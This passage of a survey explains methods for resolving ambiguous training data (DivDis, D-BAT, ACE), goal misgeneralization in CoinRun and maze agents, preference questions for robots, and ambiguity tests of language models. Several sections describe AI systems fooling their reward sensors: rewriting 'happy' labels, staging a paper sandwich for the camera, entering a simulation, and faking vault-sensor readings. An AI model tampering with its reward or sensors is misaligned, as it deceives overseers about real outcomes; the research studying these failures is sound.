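Training alone doesn't reveal which head has learned the intended rule. DivDis therefore picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, has a person label them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. The main experiments used 16 labels. If one head classifies by the bird and the other by the background, one labelled picture of a waterbird on land is enough to choose between them.

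The questions are about real pictures that two learned rules classify differently. This avoids the problem in Yudkowsky's example, where the learner asked about random pixels to refine the wrong category.

Choosing pictures at random requires more labels, because the heads give the same answer on many of the pictures. Lee and colleagues proved that 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best head and the next best. For two heads whose errors differ by 50 percentage points, 36 labels give 95% confidence. For 20 heads with the same gap between the best two, 54 labels are enough.

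The results roughly match this. In the MNIST-CIFAR pictures, where a handwritten digit sits above a car or a truck, one label was enough when the method chose the picture, and 32 were enough when the pictures were chosen at random. A person could also choose between the two heads without any new labels. Heatmaps of an ordinary training picture showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, although both gave the same answer.

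### How well DivDis worked

On fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of two such networks raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to classify images by the bird.

The researchers made similar versions of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and MultiNLI, in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared DivDis with ordinary training and with two methods for handling misleading clues. JTT ("just train twice") trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first network got wrong, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest error. Both methods need training examples where the misleading clue points to the wrong label, and these datasets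 had none. The figures show each method's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Label | Misleading clue | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
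| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" and "never" | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best in every row except the one for wavy hair, where it did worse than ordinary training. On MNIST-CIFAR it exceeded 75%, while the other methods did no better than the 50% expected by chance.

Lee and colleagues also compared how many labels each method needs. DivDis did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. One of these added the newly labelled pictures to the training data, and the other retrained only the last layer of the network on them. But DivDis also used unlabelled pictures containing the missing combinations, which the other two methods didn't. The result shows that fewer labels are needed when such pictures are available, but it is weaker evidence about which method is best without them.

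DivDis's weakest result came from ordinary CelebA, where the label is hair colour, the misleading clue is gender, and the training data still includes exceptions to the link between them. When the researchers used group labels to choose each method's settings, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis is easier to tune, but it can fail to use the information in labelled exceptions.

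Results on medical images were also mixed. In the NIH chest X-rays, DivDis raised the AUC for collapsed lungs without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers got this small gain using unlabelled X-rays, half of which showed a drain, so someone must already have marked the drains. Collapsed lungs without a drain may also be harder to see, and choosing a better rule would not change that. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, DivDis detected tumours at a new hospital with 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. Nobody had deliberately made those images ambiguous, so the gain could have more than one cause.

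### Other ways to make networks differ

Damien Teney and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that needs no unlabelled pictures. They trained many models on the same labels and penalised any two that were sensitive to the same parts of the input. Their test pictures were collages of four small images: a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label perfectly.

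Lee and colleagues ran DivDis with four heads on these collages. For each of the four images, they looked for the head whose predictions best matched it.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney's method, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Neither method got far above chance on the vehicles, the hardest of the four. Teney's method did better with up to 96 models, but Lee and colleagues' implementation of it failed on everything except the digit when the collages were twice as wide and high. On fully correlated Waterbirds, that implementation scored 33.4%, no better than an ordinary ensemble.

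In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues introduced D-BAT, which was developed at the same time as DivDis. It trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled pictures. If the two networks give "waterbird" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty for an unlabelled picture is −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂). This is near zero when the networks confidently disagree and very large when they confidently agree.

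This kind of direct disagreement, which DivDis avoids, works if every unlabelled picture shows a combination missing from the training data, because the bird rule and the background rule then disagree on all of them. Pagliardini and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which colour and shape both predict the label. If the first model uses only colour, and the unlabelled examples are all missing combinations, the second model will use only shape.

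D-BAT also did well in practice. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour and shape predicted the label equally well. An ordinary network then identified 12.3% of randomly coloured digits, while the better D-BAT network identified 90.2%. On images of a digit above a vehicle, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3%.

### What the unlabelled pictures must contain

DivDis and D-BAT both need unlabelled pictures in which the two features indicate different labels. If every waterbird in the unlabelled pictures also appears against water and every landbird against land, a bird rule and a background rule give the same answers, so no penalty on those answers can separate the rules. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods fall to chance accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR as the unlabelled pictures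 become more like the training pictures.

Designers don't have to notice the ambiguity themselves or specify backgrounds as a feature, which gives DivDis an advantage over listing features and checking for gaps. But DivDis can't find an ambiguity if none of the available data separates the two rules. If all the pictures, labelled and unlabelled, come from a greengrocer's, "red fruit" and "edible red fruit" count as one rule under DivDis's definition, and both heads may later accept a holly berry.

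The unlabelled pictures don't always have to show the same things as the test pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues trained D-BAT on the digits 0 to 4 and gave it unlabelled digits from 5 to 9 in random colours, and it still reached 90.1% accuracy on the digits it was trained to recognise. On the pictures of digits above vehicles, however, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. The researchers also warned that if the second network can easily tell the unlabelled pictures from the training pictures, it can disagree with the first network on the unlabelled ones and still fit the training ones without learning a new feature.

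The accuracy of D-BAT and DivDis also depends on the proportion of unlabelled pictures that break the link between the two features. Benoit and colleagues showed that D-BAT works best when all of them do, and DivDis when half do. At other proportions, a method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy.

The reason is that D-BAT rewards disagreement between its two networks, while DivDis rewards independence. If half the unlabelled pictures show birds on their usual background, D-BAT still pushes its second network to contradict the first on those pictures, although the bird rule and the background rule both give the correct answer. If none do, the two rules disagree on every picture, so they are no longer independent, and DivDis penalises the pair it should find. Benoit and colleagues proved, in a version with points on a plane, that the second rule is then a diagonal compromise between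 the two. Designers who have not labelled the pictures will usually not know how many show birds on their usual background.

Some methods compare labelled data from several "environments", such as hospitals, and look for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the misleading features behave the same way in every environment, the intended feature can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data. Its theory also predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

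### Why more heads do not help

Benoit and colleagues proved that adding more heads will not necessarily cover every plausible rule. For n test pictures, where n is a power of two, there can be 2n − 1 rules that all differ from each other on at least half the pictures, and none of them is more accurate than chance.

A method that selects rules only for diversity could miss the correct one. Suppose four pictures all show waterbirds. The method could return seven rules, one that labels all four pictures "landbird" and six that each label a different pair "landbird" and the other two pictures "waterbird". Any two of these rules agree on at most two pictures, and none labels more than two correctly.

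These methods therefore work partly because of the network's inductive bias, and Benoit and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran DivDis on fully correlated Waterbirds with ten combinations of network design and pretraining, assuming each time that somebody would pick the better head. The table gives worst-group accuracies for four of these combinations.

| Network | Pretraining | DivDis |
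|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled photographs from ImageNet | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | The same photographs without labels (MoCo-v2) | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 25.0% |
| Vision transformer | Labelled photographs from ImageNet | 22.7% |

Without pretraining, neither head learned to classify pictures reliably by the bird. DivDis had still found rules that networks learn easily. When the researchers trained pairs of fresh networks on the answers of such heads, the two networks in a pair agreed on new pictures about as often as networks trained on the true labels did. These results fit the argument that pretraining can make a familiar concept simple enough to learn, but the transformer's result shows that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee it.

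Extra heads did not make up for a worse network. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. With the best network, accuracy fell as the team added heads, up to 64. The best network design also depended on the unlabelled data. In a D-BAT experiment that kept the training pictures the same, a simple network scored 89.2% and a ResNet 56.7% with one set of unlabelled pictures. With another set, the simple network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

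The 70.5% result is the closest outside check on the original 82.4%. Benoit and colleagues used the published code but turned off the random alterations of training pictures that DivDis normally uses. They also used a standard copy of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues had rebuilt theirs. The lower figure still supports the main finding, because the same network scored 30.1% with ordinary training.

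### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong described the same problem in AI alignment in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In his example, an AI is rewarded for images of smiling people, which have the word "happy" written on them, while images of non-smiling people have "sad" written on them. The AI then gains the ability to change the text, so it can write "happy" on an image of someone who isn't smiling. Armstrong calls this "model splintering", because features that always occurred together in the AI's picture of the world no longer do.

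Concept extrapolation means carrying the intended concept over to a new situation. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman introduce it with the tank story in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) lists broader uses, such as dealing with AI systems that tamper with their own reward signal, but these are proposals, not test results.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test, of an algorithm called ACE. ACE is designed not to depend on one exact proportion of missing combinations, so the user sets only a minimum. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a minimum of 10%, ACE finds the 50 pictures that score highest as "waterbird" on the first head and "landbird" on the second, and the 50 that score highest the other way round. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those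 100 pictures, but not on the other 900.

The bird rule and the background rule together fully satisfy this penalty if at least 10% of the pictures really break the link, with half of those breaking it in each direction. DivDis requires the two rules to be independent on the unlabelled data, while D-BAT requires them to disagree on all of it.

Daniels and colleagues compared the three methods on six fully correlated collections, varying the proportion of missing combinations from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true proportion was 10%. ACE with a minimum of 50% did best when the true proportion was 50% or more, but did poorly when it was lower. The team suggested estimating the proportion by raising the minimum until the penalty on held-out data rises sharply. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the cut-off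 knowing the right answers.

They also tested ordinary Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions left in. Worst-group accuracy was 70.9% for ACE with a minimum of 50%, 67.7% for DivDis, 51.1% for ordinary training and 33.1% for D-BAT. The gap between ACE and DivDis is smaller than the variation between runs. ACE was clearly better at recovering the other rule: its second head identified the background in 90.7% of pictures, against 72.9% for DivDis. The DivDis accuracy is again lower than its original team reported, as Lee and colleagues had found at least 81.0% on ordinary Waterbirds.

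Outside image classification, *CoinRun* (2023) applied ACE to a game-playing agent, and Daniels and colleagues tried it on a problem closer to Armstrong's smiling faces. Small language models judged from a description whether a diamond was still in a vault. In the labelled examples the sensors were always accurate, so "the diamond is there" and "the sensors report a diamond" fitted equally well. In the unlabelled examples, somebody might have tampered with the sensors. ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method at telling real diamonds from faked readings. That method compares several sensors for signs of tampering, which ACE doesn't do. However, ACE relied on prior knowledge that tampering only ever hides a bad outcome.

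Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can also differ on an irrelevant feature, such as the film used for the tank photographs. In that case, no amount of labelling would produce a tank detector.

### Which method has the most support

The choice of method depends first on whether the training data has any labelled exceptions. If it does, and the designers know each example's group, methods that give the exceptions extra weight have performed better, as JTT's 26-point lead on CelebA shows.

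If it has none, the best-supported approach is to train two heads on a suitable pretrained network, using unlabelled data from where the classifier will be used, and then label a few pictures on which the heads differ. Of the methods for this, ACE has the best results across different proportions of missing combinations. But those results come from its developers, who list the algorithm as "patent pending". Two of them work at Aligned AI, a company that helped to fund the work. DivDis has more outside testing and is a reasonable choice when about half the unlabelled pictures are likely to break the link. But the outside tests used the correct test answers to match heads to rules, so they measure how often a good head existed, not how often a team with a handful of labels would have found it.

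## Experiments with game agents and robots

In the image experiments, researchers decided which pictures a classifier would see, but an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions, partly determines what it will encounter next. If it has learned a goal from ambiguous data, it may move toward or create situations in which that goal conflicts with the intended one.

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and receive a numerical reward for good results. These rewards guide an agent's learning as labels guide a classifier's. Several goals can fit every reward an agent has received, just as several reward functions can fit one person's behaviour.

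### Food in the room

Taylor and colleagues imagine designers who want a system to put food in a room. They place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad. Or they have someone press a button that delivers a reward whenever there is food in the room. The training data fits two goals, "there is food in the room" and "the camera, the scale and the person all register food".

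To tell these goals apart, someone would have to hang a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Nobody is likely to do that during training, and a classifier would probably never see such a scene. But an agent with the second goal would set up the scene itself if that were easier than getting a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding sensors would work for long against a very capable system, which could learn to fool the new sensors too.

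One proposal is to score a situation by what it implies about later observations. If the system moved the camera, for example, it would see that a fake sandwich was only paper. In this sketch, a function φ summarises each state of the world S by the features that best predict what the system would observe next. The score is U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖², where G is a state in which a person really has put a sandwich in the room. The fake scores badly because it predicts different observations from G.

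A system could get around this by plugging its own inputs into a simulated world in which every later observation looks right. Taylor and colleagues propose requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it can still look around and find no sandwich, so that state is far from G. Because φ can't jump, the next state must also be far from G. They thought this plausible but had not tested it. They also saw little reason for a system to build a virtual world to avoid fetching a sandwich, and were more worried about very difficult tasks.

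### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on unintended goals uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so the rewards fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well.

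The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal.

Stuart Armstrong and four colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got nearly all its coins by bumping into them by chance.

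When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and larger shares reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even an agent trained with coins anywhere in only the rightmost 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

Both "go right" and "reach the end wall" were unintended goals that fitted the training levels. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by testing the agent with a wall it could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, even though both were trained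 on the same levels.

The team found similar failures in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

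In each case the experimenters rearranged the game. The results show that an agent can competently pursue an unintended goal, but no agent created its own misleading situation, which the system with the paper sandwich would do.

### Which goal an agent learns

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice is a mistake only if the designers meant "line", and the training was also consistent with "yellow".

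In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually guided agents' choices after training more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, 12 of them on one object and 96 on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

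Training did not reward the agents for ranking unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the chance that an agent prefers A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B)). An object that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance of being preferred. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

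The agents' preferences also depended on earlier training. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new features, so reversing the order of training could change their final preferences. An inductive bias can therefore come partly from an agent's training history. Brown and Young's simple model predicts preferences from that history with good accuracy, but they tested it only in these small mazes.

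Sometimes a person can read the learned rule directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple checks on the squares around it. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route that worked in its one training layout, not how to find the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it lost its skill as well as failing to reach the goal.

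### Training on the levels that go wrong

A discriminating level is one on which the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% of such levels in training was enough for CoinRun, but other games need more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of discriminating levels in three maze games.

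| Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share of discriminating levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish it usually lies on | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Ordinary training favours a high average reward, so rare exceptions may have no effect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training ends with an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce that agent.

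Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore train for low regret, which is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward on a level. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret for the agent to train on. An agent that ignores the cheese has a regret close to 1 on levels where it misses cheese it could easily have reached, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. They proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

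Existing adversaries fall short of that ideal but still helped. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the versions tested worked when 1% of levels were discriminating. The strongest worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was discriminating, but it relied on the best possible score for each level, which the researchers had calculated and designers rarely know. A more realistic version compared the agent's score with its own previous best on that level. In the keys game, high scores on the discriminating levels were too rare for this to work, and the strongest adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this comparison.

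If training contains no discriminating levels, the adversary has to be able to create them. It succeeded when its edits could produce such levels and failed otherwise. The method also needs the reward to be correct on those levels. If the reward comes from the camera, the scale and the button, a paper sandwich receives full reward, so its measured regret is zero and the adversary has no incentive to select it.

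### Asking about the coin

An agent could also ask for help when the coin is in an unfamiliar place. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for the next action whenever it was unsure what to do. The agent got more coins this way, but asking at random moments worked better. When it asked because it was unsure, it was mostly at the far wall and had already passed the coin.

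The problem seems to be that the agent's internal state didn't represent the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers to decide when to call the expert, using levels where the coin had been moved. The helper that received the game's images called the expert on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The helper that received only the agent's internal state called on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one. It had apparently learned to call near ledges, where coins often lay. KWIK learning has a similar weakness, because a learner cannot request help with a distinction that none of its rules makes.

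Armstrong's team first had an agent record images from the opening 50 steps of 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The ACE algorithm then produced two possible goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one typical picture of success for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals with no human choice. The method is proprietary, and the team tested it on only one game.

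### What a demonstration leaves open

Robots that follow instructions can have the same problem. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If every recording of a task comes from the same scene, a model can identify the task from the scene as easily as from the words. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data helps only when it adds the relevant variation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters the appearance of training recordings and teaches a model to predict future features that stay the same despite those changes. The model succeeded in 69.1% of trials on a test of visual robustness, 11.4 percentage points more than the best alternative.

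A robot can instead learn what someone wants from demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was busy watching the cup.

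In their model, a movement has features φᵢ, such as its distance from the laptop, and the person gives each feature a weight θᵢ. The chance that the person demonstrates a movement is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ), where βᵢ is how much attention they pay to feature i. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. A product of zero could mean that the feature doesn't matter (θᵢ = 0) or that the person neglected it (βᵢ = 0), in which case θᵢ could be anything.

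The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. Features that people attend to usually vary little. The robot compares the observed variation with simulations in which the feature does or doesn't matter, and a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot could miss a neglected feature that hardly varies because of how the room is arranged, since it might treat the low variation as a sign that the person controlled the feature.

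The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this raised the quality of the learned goal by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Extra demonstrations without such an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first did no better.

### Questions aimed at the gaps

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. Before it asks anything, the robot sorts the features into three groups and corrects its estimates of their weights.

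| Group | Example | Belief about the weight before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | The estimate from the demonstrations, with its uncertainty |
| Left open | Distance to the person | Flat, with no value favoured |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to zero |

The flat belief matters because careless demonstrations can still mislead a learner. If the arm happened to pass close to the person several times, an ordinary learner might infer that the person likes this, and would then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

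The robot then picks the pair of movements for which it expects the person's choice to give the most information about the weights. Suppose two movements differ only in their distance from the laptop, and the robot assigns a 98% probability to the person choosing one of them. The answer can provide at most 0.14 bits of information. If they differ in their distance from the person and the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, the answer can provide up to 1 bit. Because the prior is flat only on the neglected features, the standard rule for choosing questions selects pairs that differ on those features. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it.

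Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the four features that mattered. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the corrected prior gave results 13.0% better than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated people had ignored both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading evidence about the ignored features accounted for much of the gain.

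Telling the simulated people where to look had a drawback. When only one feature was open, results improved over the first few questions and then declined. The answers concerned that feature alone, so the robot learned nothing more about how to balance it against the others.

Twelve people then answered ten questions about the coffee task for each of two neglected features. The corrected prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned goal, and the two together improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But participants didn't significantly prefer the explanations, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

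This study tested the questions, not the robot's ability to find the gaps. A simulated person supplied the demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which features those demonstrations had neglected. The researchers also told participants the task's four aims, so the robot was recovering a goal that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

The team also had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen containing a cat and a stove. After ten questions, the corrected method kept the knife away from whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected, while standard preference learning brought the knife closer to it. When the neglected feature was whether the blade pointed at the cat, both methods behaved similarly, probably because the available movements varied so much in direction that almost any questions would have covered that feature.

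### Features that are not on the list

The method only sorts the candidate features it is given, so it can't find one that is missing from the list. If nobody had listed the distance to the cat, the robot couldn't distinguish two movements that differed only in that distance, and it would predict that asking about them would provide no information. If the person chose movements that avoided the cat, the robot would have to attribute those choices to features on the list, such as the distance to the stove.

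A feature can also drop off the list because the language model that judges relevance has instructions to reject any feature whose effect on behaviour is unclear. This saves people from questions about apples and forks, which are much like the questions about wind that worried Soares, but it could also remove an unusual feature that matters. Merker and colleagues mention that designers could have a language model write the list from a description of the task, but the robot would then depend on the language model to include the cat.

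## Tests of language models given ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this in-context learning. For example, a user who wants to sort sentences into categories can write a few with their labels and then one without, and the model supplies the missing label. The model's internal numbers don't change, so the examples affect only its answers to that prompt. The examples can still be ambiguous in the same way as training labels.

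In-context learning allows a fairer comparison with people than the image experiments do. An image network may need thousands of pictures, but a language model needs only a few lines of text, and a person can be given the same lines. Both the person and the model start with a concept of animals and have to work out whether the examples are about animals.

### Two features in every sentence

Tamkin and colleagues used this comparison in a test called AmbiBench. Each sentence has two features that could explain its label, and the task is to label it X or Y according to one of them. There are three pairs of features, and each feature defines one task, making six in total.

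| One feature | The other feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal | Indoors or outdoors | The duck is in the canyon |
| Religious or secular leader | "He" or "she" | She is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Proper name or common noun | Negated or not | Christopher Nolan could not be in the house |

In the first experiment, people and models saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third. Suppose "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y. Then "The hiker is in the meadow" is X if the label depends on the place, and Y if it depends on whether the subject is human. One version of the instruction named the feature that mattered, and another replaced its name with the words "category withheld". Each model answered 720 prompts of each kind. Each person answered only one prompt, so that nobody could learn from earlier ones.

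When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. Both were large models trained on human feedback. Large models trained without that feedback and smaller models trained with it did much worse.

When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, except that people scored 100% on negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people because of an inductive bias that the models lack. Only 51 people took this part of the test, and about eight or nine of them would have seen each task. Someone who always goes by negation would also get the third sentence wrong when the hidden task is to spot proper names, because the two labelled sentences look the same in both tasks.

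A shared bias like this can hide an ambiguity. If designers mean "negated" and ask colleagues to check their two examples, everyone may pick the same feature and conclude that the examples define the task, even though the examples fit two rules and a model without the bias could follow either one.

### Up to twenty examples

In the second experiment, 96 people each labelled 20 sentences in a row and saw the correct answer after each one. The instruction never specified the feature that determined the label. The models received the same kind of sequence.

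The two features varied independently, so each sentence after the first had an even chance of distinguishing the two rules. The chance that both rules still fit after n sentences is 2^(1 − n), which is one in 16 after five sentences and about one in 524,000 after 20. Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until the examples show which rule is correct and then makes no mistakes. This learner gets the third sentence right 75% of the time and the sixth 97%.

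The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, but all the models fell well short of the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because the participants all came from one recruitment site and may have been tired or distracted. Size alone didn't explain the models' scores. Among the models not trained on human feedback, curie, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better than davinci, with 175 billion. Training on human feedback made curie worse and davinci much better.

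Training on a small number of ambiguous prompts had a similar effect. The team gave davinci extra training, which changes a model's internal numbers, on 272 such prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. It matched text-davinci-002 and appeared to do better over the first eight examples. A control model, trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. The human feedback data used to train text-davinci-002 may also have contained ambiguous examples, which would help explain why it did so well.

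### Categories that people share

AmbiBench's categories all have ordinary names, such as "animal" and "indoor location", and 20 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. A model that succeeds has inferred an intention that people readily share, which is easier than inferring one that can't be determined from the examples or common knowledge, such as whether a particular company wants poisonous berries in its "red fruit" category.

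*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Those biases are not always the ones a user needs. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which prompts did not make clear which feature mattered. GPT models systematically preferred some features, such as a text's sentiment, to others, such as the presence of particular words.

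Models can also learn less familiar categories about as well as people do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used a test in which people learn a made-up word such as "wudsy" from labelled sets of coloured shapes. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 got 98.7% of the last quarter of the objects right, compared with 93.2% for people. For rules that compare objects, such as "the only blue object", it scored 73.7% and people 79.2%.

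A model can label examples correctly without being able to state the rule. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 for its rule after each set, its final answer was equivalent to the true rule for 44.1% of the simpler rules and for none of those that compare objects. For "blue or green", it gave a rule that included everything green and the blue triangles and rectangles, but not the blue circles. That rule fitted 95% of the labels, so a designer who checked it against a few examples might accept it. The AmbiBench models also often failed to name the feature they were using.

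Tamkin and colleagues also took an example from office work, where common knowledge is less help. An employee wants commands that create storage on Amazon's servers and gives the model two examples. By chance, both are for people with Japanese names and both put the storage in Japan. The examples fit two rules, "always use Japan" and "use the region that the name suggests", and a company could want either. When the next request was for someone with a name like Margaret Richards, text-davinci-002 sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. It chose another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. The problem almost disappeared when the prompt included a third example that put storage in Japan for a name of the same origin as the new one. In a long command with many settings, few people would notice that the region was in doubt.

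Recent models can still be sensitive to the choice of examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a clumsily worded Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no examples in the prompt, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example it gave the breeding season, and with two it gave the incubation time. This single illustration doesn't show how often such shifts happen.

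### Letting the model choose the question

A model can also resolve an ambiguity by selecting an example whose label would settle it. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with image and text models that learned by ordinary training instead of from a prompt. After training on a few labelled examples, each model selected the unlabelled examples for which its predictions were least certain, and the researchers labelled them.

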